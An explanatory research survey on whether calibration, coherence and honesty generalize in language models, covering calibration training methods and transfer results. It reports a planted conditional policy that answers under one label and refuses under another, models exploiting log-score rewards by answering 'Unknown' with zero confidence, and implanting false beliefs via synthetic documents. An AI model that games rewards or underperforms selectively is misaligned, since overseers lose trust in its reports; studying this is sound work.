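# Can coherence, calibration and honesty be trained into language models as general dispositions?

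## What would count as a general disposition

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well how a huge body of writing continues. Developers then train it further, either on example responses (supervised fine-tuning) or by adjusting it toward those of its own answers that score a higher reward (reinforcement learning). Much of this later training concerns particular kinds of request, such as how to answer a medical question or when to refuse a dangerous one. Some of it concerns how the model handles its own knowledge on any subject, including its calibration, coherence, abstention and honesty.

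Calibration means that a speaker's stated confidence matches how often she is right at that confidence. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Coherence means that a speaker's statements agree with each other. A man is incoherent in this sense if he says that the last bus leaves at eleven and ten minutes later says that there is one at half past eleven. A listener can notice the contradiction without knowing the timetable. Abstention means declining to answer when the speaker does not know the answer or the question has none, as when a pharmacist admits that she has never heard of a drug instead of guessing the dose. Honesty means saying what one believes to be true, including about one's own conduct, as when a mechanic who forgot to tighten a wheel nut admits it when the customer asks.

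These four are second-order properties. They concern how a speaker's statements relate to what the speaker knows, to the speaker's other statements and to what the speaker did, whatever the subject. An atlas can settle whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, but not whether 70% was the right confidence to attach to that answer. A single answer can't settle that either, because it will be either right or wrong. A speaker can also have some of the four properties without the others. An honest forecaster may be badly calibrated, a careful liar can be perfectly coherent, and a model that abstains from every question never states a falsehood but is useless.

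Coherence, calibration and honesty have no subject matter of their own, so a model might be able to learn them in any one domain and then apply them in all others. This is an empirical claim, and it needs a test that could show it to be false.

### Dispositions and trained behaviors

A disposition is a tendency that shows itself across many situations, including ones unlike those in training. A trained behavior is a response learned for a particular kind of prompt, and it may not appear elsewhere. People already make this distinction when they talk about character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes someone who tells her friends the truth but regularly lies to her parents and teachers, and few people would call her honest. The distinction is a matter of degree, because nobody can test every situation. Calling a tendency a disposition implies nothing about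 what the model wants, if it wants anything, but it is partly a prediction about situations that haven't been tested.

In two studies of people, honesty and calibration generalized only modestly. Hartshorne and May's 1928 study of schoolchildren found a correlation of only about 0.20 between a child's honesty in one situation and in another, a result that skeptics about moral character have relied on since. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability assessments each, with feedback after every session. The trainees learned a good deal, nearly all of it from the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

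A good score on the training task can provide almost no evidence of what a language model will do elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built such a case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, using a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, and easy multiple-choice science questions. Every question came in two copies, identical except for a label at the front, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 transcripts taught the model two ways of responding, each beginning with a name. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this stage, the model responded as each about equally often.

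The team then used reinforcement learning on A-labeled questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. Accuracy on fresh A-labeled questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.651 before any of this training, while accuracy on B-labeled questions fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on B instead produced the reverse. Training on A had made Alice's pattern the only one the model expressed, but the model had not lost the ability to answer, since the questions were the same ones.

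Someone who saw only the A scores would conclude that the model had learned to answer science questions about as well as it could. A model that really had learned to answer under every label would have produced the same A scores.

Barzdukas and colleagues also give a small mathematical account of why. Treat the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a rule for responding to prompts:

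π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the w's are weights that sum to one. Reinforcement learning increases the average reward, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Nr_N, where each r is what that policy earns *on the training prompts*, so what a policy does on other prompts doesn't affect the average. In this toy model, every policy that earns less than the best one eventually loses all its weight, and among policies that tie for best, whichever started with more weight widens its lead. Now suppose that "honest always" and "honest on questions that look like training" earn the same reward. Which one ends up with more weight then depends on their starting weights, and therefore on what the model was like before this training began.

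The effect also appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. It appeared again in a version with six labels and twenty policies, where training on three labels reduced accuracy on the other three to zero. In another version, the labels were years. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions corrected the answers for each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

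The case is still artificial, because the researchers planted both policies themselves, marked the boundary with an explicit string, and found it hard to relax all of the artificial features at once. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a split. It does show that a split can exist without showing up in the training score, or even in the score on new questions of the same kind.

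### Five kinds of transfer

Researchers often describe a test as "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. But a test can differ from the training data in subject, format or incentives, and a model may cope with one kind of difference and not another. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025), for instance, treats transfer to new domains and transfer to new ways of reporting confidence as separate questions. Five kinds of transfer are worth distinguishing. To illustrate them, suppose a model has learned, on trivia questions, to attach a well-calibrated percentage to each answer.

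1. New questions. The model gets trivia that it did not see in training, in the same format.
2. New subject matter. The questions are now about law or medicine, and the model still states a percentage.
3. A new task or answer format. Instead of stating a percentage, the model has to pick which of two questions it is more likely to get right.
4. Pressure against the virtue. The user insists on a confident answer, or the scoring pays for bluffing.
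5. A different virtue. Calibration training turns out also to make the model readier to admit that something it said earlier was false.

The list runs roughly from near to far, though a model could pass a later test and fail an earlier one. Success on new questions is necessary for any claim of learning but is weak evidence of a disposition. The model that refused every B-labeled question had passed that test on A. Testing under pressure matters most for honesty, because the untested situations that worry people are mostly ones in which a false statement would bring some advantage. Transfer to a different virtue is the most demanding test, and a model could fail it and still have a narrower disposition, just as many well-calibrated people tell lies.

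### How well taught facts transfer

To count as general dispositions, coherence, calibration and honesty should not have to transfer more widely than facts learned in training do. If such facts regularly fail to transfer between two settings, it is not unusual for a trait like honesty to fail to transfer between them too.

Under good conditions, what a model learns in training transfers well. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to treat false statements as true. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training on machine-written articles, textbook passages and news stories that are consistent with the statement. One of the 24 statements was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. The test tasks were very different from the documents, such as writing code for a smart oven, writing safety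 rules for a commercial bakery, or roughly estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models mostly responded in line with what they had learned. They continued to do so when told that their training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Variety in the documents was a main reason for the wide transfer.

The exceptions were statements that contradict basic knowledge, and they show that even a fact can be present in one setting and missing in another. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when prompted to criticize a passage asserting it.

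The best-known gap was reported earlier, in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. The results for real facts were similar. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. The models could make the inference when the original sentence was in the prompt, so the failure was in using a fact they had learned in only one direction.

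Later work has reduced the reversal curse but not eliminated it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, again found that models could almost never reverse facts learned through plain fine-tuning, but almost always could when the same facts were in the prompt. They closed the gap by having a model write rephrasings and inferences, including reversals, and adding these to the training data. They also found some reversal without the added data when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a different addition to the training data overcomes the curse in ordinary models.

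Changing the training objective can work too. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each sentence and trained models to fill them in. Reversal accuracy on the invented celebrities reached 45.0% in one model and 86.4% in another, compared with near zero under standard training. But this worked only if the training sometimes required the model to predict the item that the reversed question asks for. Inside the models, the fact and its reverse appeared to be stored as two separate entries. In studies of virtues, too, behavior that looks like one general piece of learning may be two local pieces.

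Wording alone can produce an equally large gap. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on identical sentences about the capitals of fictional countries. Both completed "The capital of X is" almost without error. Given "- Capital of X:" instead, one copy succeeded 0.0% of the time and the other 97.7%. This difference came entirely from an earlier stage, in which the second copy was trained on five ways of asking for other facts. Training on currencies worked nearly as well, and training on capitals with wrong answers still helped a great deal. This is mildly encouraging for virtues, because a way of using facts carried over regardless of which facts it was trained on. But accuracy reached only 16.5% and 22.7% on two request forms that shared little wording with those used in training.

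A model may also recall a fact without being able to build on it. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) paired places with animals by continent, so that Paris went with the crab, and tested whether a model that had never seen Munich's animal would also answer "crab" for Munich. Across 70 such relations and eleven models, success was more closely associated with how easily a simple linear classifier could read the underlying fact from the model's internal state than with whether the model could recall the fact.

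If a virtue transferred as well as facts do, it would therefore extend to new subjects and indirect uses when the training data were varied, but it would still fail in odd places, often because of phrasing. So a failure in a new format need not mean that the model learned nothing general. The comparison is imperfect because the cake temperature is a fixed number, while a calibrated model has to work out a new confidence for each question.

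### Two measures and an invented example

Two numbers recur in work on calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, counting each bin by how many answers it holds:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

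Discrimination is usually reported as AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUC, or the reverse. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence on every question has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the same model stated 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one, its AUC would be 1 and its ECE nearly 40 points.

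Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question in some field but is right 60% of the time, a calibration gap of 30 points. Training closes the gap by lowering its stated confidence to 60%. The model might have learned to track how likely it is to be right, or just to subtract 30 points. Testing it on new questions from the same field cannot show which it learned.

In a field where the model is right 85% of the time, it would have said 90% before training, a gap of 5 points. If it learned to subtract 30, it now says 60%, and the gap is 25 points in the other direction. The learned behavior transferred completely, but calibration did not. AUC would have hinted at this, since subtracting the same amount from every number leaves their order unchanged, and here AUC stays at 0.5 throughout. Steyvers and colleagues may have seen a mild version in a real model, whose calibration error rose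 on one of three unfamiliar test sets, though not significantly.

Something similar may have happened to people. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that the trainees in the calibration study had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, later gave 500 general-knowledge questions to fifteen of those trainees and twelve untrained people. The trainees were better calibrated. But they got about two thirds of the questions right, much as they had at the end of their training, and the researchers conceded that the test's difficulty might just have happened to suit them. So they split the questions into easy and hard ones and divided the difference in average confidence by the difference in accuracy. Someone who adjusts fully to difficulty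 scores 1. The trainees averaged 0.30 and the untrained people 0.37, which was not a significant difference. The invented model, at 60% in both fields, would score 0.

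## Training calibrated confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so all problems of the same type had the same target.

### Confidence from agreement

Steyvers and colleagues gave each question its own target and trained on several subjects at once. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The figures here are for GPT-4.1-mini unless otherwise noted.

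For each training question, they drew ten answers from the model and counted how many matched the most common one. Six matching answers out of ten give an agreement score of 0.6. A model is more likely to be right when its answers agree, but the score is far too high to use directly as a confidence. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, an agreement score of 0.8 might go with an accuracy of only 35%. They therefore used the model's actual accuracy at each agreement score as the target. They added a random shift of up to five points in either direction so that the model wouldn't just learn a short list of numbers.

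Each training example consists of a question, the model's own most common answer, which may well be wrong, and the target confidence. Fine-tuning on these examples supplies no new facts, and accuracy hardly changed, so a rise in AUC can't be a side effect of better answers. The target also depends on how consistent the model's answers are, so this sort of calibration is partly a form of self-consistency.

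The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and TriviaQA (short-answer trivia). Both measures improved greatly on new questions from the same three sets. On GSM8K, for instance, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The initial ECE was so high partly because the team had dropped many questions on which all ten answers agreed, leaving a set that the model mostly got wrong.

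They then tested the model on three datasets not used in training: TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception), MetaMedQA (clinical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). In the table, "number" means the model was trained to state its confidence as a number, and "comparison" means it was trained to pick the question it is more likely to get right. A dagger marks a statistically significant change from before training. All the scores are for confidence stated as a number.

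| Test set | Measure | Before | Number | Comparison | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA | AUC | 0.67 | 0.73† | 0.63 | 0.76† |
| MetaMedQA | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18† | 0.27 | 0.15† |
| MetaMedQA | AUC | 0.71 | 0.75† | 0.69 | 0.79† |
| LegalBench | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20† | 0.27† | 0.15† |
| LegalBench | AUC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66† |

After training on numbers alone, only the medical set showed a significant improvement in both ECE and AUC. The legal set showed a clear improvement only in ECE, and TruthfulQA only in AUC, with its ECE worsening from 0.10 to 0.18.

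The TruthfulQA result looks odd, but it may come from training on questions that the model mostly got wrong, which would teach it to state lower confidence in general. That helps on a set where the original gap was 33 points and can hurt on one where it was only 10. The invented model that learned to subtract 30 is a more extreme case of the same thing. But subtraction alone doesn't change AUC, and AUC rose here, so the model must also have learned something about which answers to doubt.

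### Stating a number and comparing two questions

The comparison task tests whether the learning transfers to a different format. The model receives two questions, predicts which one it is more likely to answer correctly, and then answers both. If a model used the same internal estimate of its chances in both tasks, training on one should improve its performance on the other.

As the table shows, training a model only on comparisons mostly did not make it better at stating numerical confidence. To test the reverse, Steyvers and colleagues scored comparisons by whether the model picked the question with the higher agreement score, and separately by whether it picked the one it went on to answer correctly. Training on numerical confidence moved the agreement-based score from 0.59 to 0.57 on TruthfulQA and from 0.55 to 0.50 on LegalBench, and left it at 0.67 on MetaMedQA. Steyvers and colleagues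 conclude that the model learned two separate routines. That may be slightly too strong, because two of the twelve cross-task results changed significantly, both for the better. The correctness-based score on MetaMedQA rose from 0.66 to 0.74 after training on numerical confidence, and training on comparisons, which contains no numbers, lowered ECE on LegalBench.

Training on both tasks together produced the best results on stated numbers, with lower ECE and higher AUC than number training alone on all three unfamiliar sets. Pooled across the three, AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.76. The agreement-based comparison score also rose, from 0.67 to 0.73. For Llama 3.1 70B, joint training also improved stated numbers (AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74) but not comparisons, where it scored 0.66, compared with 0.69 for comparison training alone.

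The joint result suggests that practice at a second way of expressing confidence helps the first carry over to new subjects. It doesn't show transfer to a new task, because the model had trained on both. Testing for that would require asking the jointly trained model to express its confidence in a third way, such as choosing how much to bet, which the study did not do. Training on varied subjects also seems to have helped. When the team trained the comparison task on only one of the three question sets, scores on the other two improved little or not at all, and sometimes fell.

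### Rewarding a truthful number

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to set a target confidence for every training question in advance. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these targets if the reward is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest reward, on average, when the model states its true chance of being right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put such a rule into the training of reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The usual reward in that training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and the stated confidence has no effect. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a penalty:

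reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

Suppose the model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 1.0, it pays nothing 70% of the time and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 0.30. Bluffing costs more than the truth, and so does false modesty, since reporting 0.5 costs 0.25. For a true chance p, the average penalty is

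p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report affects only the second part, which is zero when q equals p.

That takes care of the number, but the model also chooses the answer. A model could make calibration trivially easy by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. It would then pay no penalty at all. Whether this trick pays depends on what an honest attempt earns. With a truthful report, the expected reward under RLCR is

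p − p(1 − p) = p²

A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.25 on average, and one with a 70% chance earns 0.49. Because the average score, p², rises with the probability p that the answer is correct, the best strategy is to give the most likely answer and state its true probability.

This argument fails for the log score, another well-known proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, earns an average of 0.5 for correctness and loses 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0. The reward therefore favors deliberately wrong answers whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

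With the log penalty, a larger reward for correctness shrinks the problem but can't remove it. The penalty has no upper limit, and however large the reward, the expected penalty exceeds the expected reward for sufficiently unlikely answers. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is enough. This is why Damani and colleagues' proof requires a bounded scoring rule. Boundedness alone is not sufficient, because the correctness reward also has to be large enough. If the Brier penalty is doubled and the correctness reward stays at 1, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative for p between 0 and one half.

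Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit the loophole. They trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 3B, under several rewards. On the easier problems in the DeepMath-103K mathematics set, accuracy was 53% with a reward for correctness alone and 51% with RLCR's reward. It was almost zero with the log score and the doubled Brier penalty, even though both rewards still gave 1 for a right answer. By the end of such a run, the model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

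On reading questions with some of the relevant text missing, accuracy on the hardest questions was 21% with the correctness reward and 20% with RLCR's, but 10% with the doubled penalty and 2% with the log score. Accuracy fell only a little on two other sets, one of which had the same reading questions with nothing missing. So training doesn't always produce the behavior that the reward favors.

Rewards that are maximized by the same confidence report can also have different effects on a model whose reports fall short of that optimum. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned toward the error that their reward penalized less.

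### From one set of questions to others

A proper scoring rule determines which reported confidence scores best on the training questions, but it implies nothing about other questions, as the case of Alice and Bob showed. Experiments are needed to find out how far the habit extends.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a numerical confidence score.

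On new questions of the same kind, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.50, and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%.

The test on unfamiliar material averaged six question sets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and two kinds of mathematics:

| Model | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
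|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.54 | 53.3% |
| Trained on correctness alone | 0.46 | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| Trained with RLCR | 0.21 | 0.68 | 56.2% |

Both ECE and AUC improved, and AUC was about as high as on the training task. This is good evidence that the model did not merely subtract from its confidence, since it learned to sort right answers from wrong ones on reading questions and could still do so on quite different subjects. Calibration in the strict sense transferred less well. The ECE of 0.21 is half what it was before training, but seven times the ECE on the training task.

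A second model, trained only to judge whether the first one's answers were right, did nearly as well as RLCR on questions like those in training, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.66. On unfamiliar datasets, its AUC fell to 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why RLCR generalizes better: writing about uncertainty helps, the model had to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improved during training, and a model judging its own answers can reuse the internal states that produced them.

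Without the written analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When the correctness-trained model was prompted to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. Writing about doubt evidently helps a little, but most of the improvement came from the reward.

Training on mathematics gave a weaker version of the same result. On five unfamiliar datasets, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.25 and AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.60. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand improved these to 0.18 and 0.66, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% before any training.

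RLCR also improved coherence somewhat. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidence in all the answers it might give should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. On HotpotQA, the sums clustered tightly around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets, where calibration was also weaker, they exceeded 100%, though by less than the correctness-trained model's sums did.

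### One number for several kinds of doubt

Someone may be 60% sure of an answer because the question is hard, or because she noticed a step in her working that might be wrong. Two recent studies argue that calibration transfers imperfectly partly because models are trained to give one number that covers every source of uncertainty, though the studies divide confidence in different ways.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish a model's confidence before it reasons from its confidence after it answers. Before the model starts to reason, its confidence can depend only on the question, so the sensible target is the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. After it answers, its confidence can also depend on how the attempt went, so the target should be whether that particular answer is right. Their method, CALIBER, has the model report both confidence levels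 and trains each on its own target. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on math problems with numerical answers, and also ran RLCR under the same conditions.

RLCR lowered ECE on all three unfamiliar test sets for both models, but its effect on AUC was less consistent. For the 30-billion-parameter model, AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.81 on trivia but stayed at about 0.62 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The scores reported for CALIBER are those of its second number. On GPQA, CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE from 0.42 to 0.09, but AUC only went from 0.58 to 0.59. The model's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy on average, but was no better at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones. For the larger model, both measures improved, ECE from 0.25 to 0.03 and AUC from 0.63 to 0.73.

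In the same study, one of the rival methods produced a model with low ECE and almost no discrimination. With this method, the model states its confidence only before answering. On the math problems, the larger model had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUC of 0.508, so it had learned little more than to state its average score. On trivia, where its average was different, its ECE was 0.18.

The most instructive experiment swapped the two targets. In the smaller model, the swapped version was as well calibrated on the training subject as the unswapped version, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which the models got about 5% right, its ECE was 0.53 against 0.30. It was also worse on the other two unfamiliar sets. As in the artificial case of Alice and Bob, the two ways of training gave nearly the same calibration error on the training subject and clearly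 different errors elsewhere, but this time in a realistic setting.

*Confidence is Not Universal* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that confidence means different things in two families of tasks: those where the model has to reason its way to an answer, and those where it has to find or copy the answer from material it has been given. The effects of training on confidence carried over between tasks in the same family. In the reasoning family, training often improved calibration without loss of accuracy. It also changed how the models worked, for example by making the length of their reasoning depend on their confidence. Across families, training damaged both calibration and accuracy.

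The proposed remedy is to split confidence into two quantities, uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about whether the model has found the right evidence. With that change, supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to restore transfer between the families. If this holds up widely, calibration is more like two skills than one. The result also suggests that transfer had failed because of how the models were asked for their confidence, since they could learn both kinds of uncertainty once they could express them separately.

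The strong claim that universal calibration fails doesn't fit easily with RLCR's results. HotpotQA is largely a task of finding evidence in a given text, yet training on it improved the average over six datasets that included mathematics and science. The method may explain the difference, since RLCR used reinforcement learning and had the model write out its doubts. HotpotQA also requires some reasoning to connect two paragraphs, and an average over six datasets can hide a loss on one of them. Steyvers and colleagues may have avoided the problem by mixing math problems with trivia from the start.

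### Transfer in one direction

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, found that calibration can transfer better in one direction than in the other. They used RLCR's reward to train Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, on HotpotQA questions without any of the supporting paragraphs. They then tested it on MedCaseReasoning, where the model must diagnose a patient from a written case. ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.45, while AUC stayed at 0.65. When they trained on the medical cases and tested on HotpotQA, ECE fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, and AUC dropped from 0.64 to 0.62. They suggest that this is because the two tasks require reasoning of different complexity.

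The paper's results on the training tasks suggest a simpler explanation. Training on HotpotQA raised the model's AUC on new HotpotQA questions from 0.64 to 0.84, but training on medical cases lowered its AUC on new cases of the same kind from 0.65 to 0.62. The medical training did not improve the model's ability to tell its right diagnoses from its wrong ones, so there was no improvement to transfer. It is still a little disappointing that the large gain in discrimination on HotpotQA did not carry over to the medical cases.

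Here too, the results depended on how the model was asked. In the method the paper is named after, the model lists several possible answers, including "None of the above", and assigns them probabilities that add up to 100%. In this format, training on medical cases did help on HotpotQA, lowering ECE from 0.32 to 0.24 and raising AUC slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73.

A similar contrast appeared when the team trained on medical exam questions and tested on MMLU-Pro, which covers fourteen broad fields. With a single stated confidence, ECE improved from 0.24 to 0.17, but AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. With a full distribution, ECE improved from 0.09 to 0.05 and AUC from 0.77 to 0.80. Having to assign probabilities to rival answers probably makes it harder for a model to give the same low confidence to everything. On olympiad mathematics, however, where a model usually works toward one result and has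 no natural list of rivals, the full distribution reduced accuracy and AUC until further training made up most of the loss.

### When every answer gets 95%

Reinforcement learning is limited in practice as a way of teaching confidence, because a model can learn only from the confidence values it states during training, and most models start out using very few different values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers had the same few high values as right ones.

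The mathematics of the training explains why this is hard to escape. In a simplified version, where the model picks one of a fixed set of confidence values, the push toward or away from each value is

(how often the model states it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

If a model states a confidence of 0.3 once in a thousand attempts, the push toward 0.3 can be at most about a thousandth of the possible difference in reward, even when 0.3 is exactly right. Nearly all the adjustment goes to values the model already favors.

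Training with RLCR lowered the average error, but the model's confidence stayed bunched. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, about 0.25 times the drop in accuracy. The human trainees in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's test scored 0.30 on a similar measure of how far confidence follows difficulty. Even with a well-designed reward, the model still adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty, much as they did.

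The team's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each training question. Each answer's target confidence was the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 answers that were correct, and the answer's own score (1 if correct, 0 if not). They chose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model would train on a confidence of 0.2 as often as 0.9. They trained the model's confidence on all the answers but its reasoning only on the correct ones, so that it would not learn to copy mistakes.

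The training used only mathematics. The unfamiliar tests were eight sets of mostly factual and reading questions. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUC, mathematics | ECE, unfamiliar | AUC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

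All three kinds of training appear to work on mathematics. On unfamiliar subjects, the supervised stage alone nearly halved ECE but made AUC worse. The model's tendency to state lower confidence transferred to these subjects, but its ability to identify which answers warranted lower confidence did not. Reinforcement learning improved both measures, and combining it with the supervised stage improved them most. Adding the supervised stage also improved ECE and AUC on unfamiliar sets for each of the four other reinforcement learning methods tested.

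Across the eight unfamiliar sets, the correlation between the RLCR model's average confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73 when CalibSFT came first. Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score would not change this correlation, so the improvement suggests that confidence had begun to follow difficulty on subjects outside the training.

Supervised training raised AUC on unfamiliar sets for Steyvers and colleagues but lowered it for Wang, Luo and colleagues, and it isn't clear why. The studies used different models and targets, but the most visible difference is that Steyvers and colleagues took questions from three varied sources, while Wang, Luo and colleagues used only mathematics.

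### Predicting failure in longer tasks

All of these experiments concern a model's confidence in an answer it has given or is about to give. When a model works as an agent, taking dozens of steps toward a goal, it is more useful to estimate along the way whether the whole attempt will succeed. An agent that predicted it was likely to fail could hand the task to a person, though models may not act on the confidence they state.

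Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state this probability at every step. A Brier reward scored each stated probability against the final outcome of the attempt. The three simulated environments were household chores described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop).

With recorded attempts, AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on the chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the games and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the shop. But a crude predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output, and ignored its stated confidence, scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. The longer an attempt has gone on, the more likely it is to fail, and a model can learn this without any insight into how it is doing. After Hathidara removed the part of the stated confidence that these two quantities could predict, its AUC was still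 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with 0.53, 0.48 and 0.51 for the untrained model. So the gain was partly genuine, and mostly genuine in the shop.

The choice of scoring rule made little difference to AUC. In the shop, six different rewards for confidence gave AUCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error, although Hathidara classes only three of the six as proper scoring rules. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding, because they measured whether confidence was too high or too low overall, which AUC does not measure.

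Hathidara also trained the agent while it was doing the chores. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent succeeded at as many tasks as before. AUC over the first three steps rose modestly, by between 0.05 and 0.10 depending on the reward, though for one of the four rewards the gain was barely distinguishable from zero.

Hathidara tested what the agent had learned by comparing its attempts in two ways. Comparing attempts at different tasks shows whether confidence tracks task difficulty. Comparing several attempts at the same task holds difficulty constant, so it shows whether the agent can tell that a particular attempt is going wrong. The trained agent did well on the first comparison and could recognize from its opening step which tasks it would fail. It did much worse on the second, although some early signal appeared in the text games.

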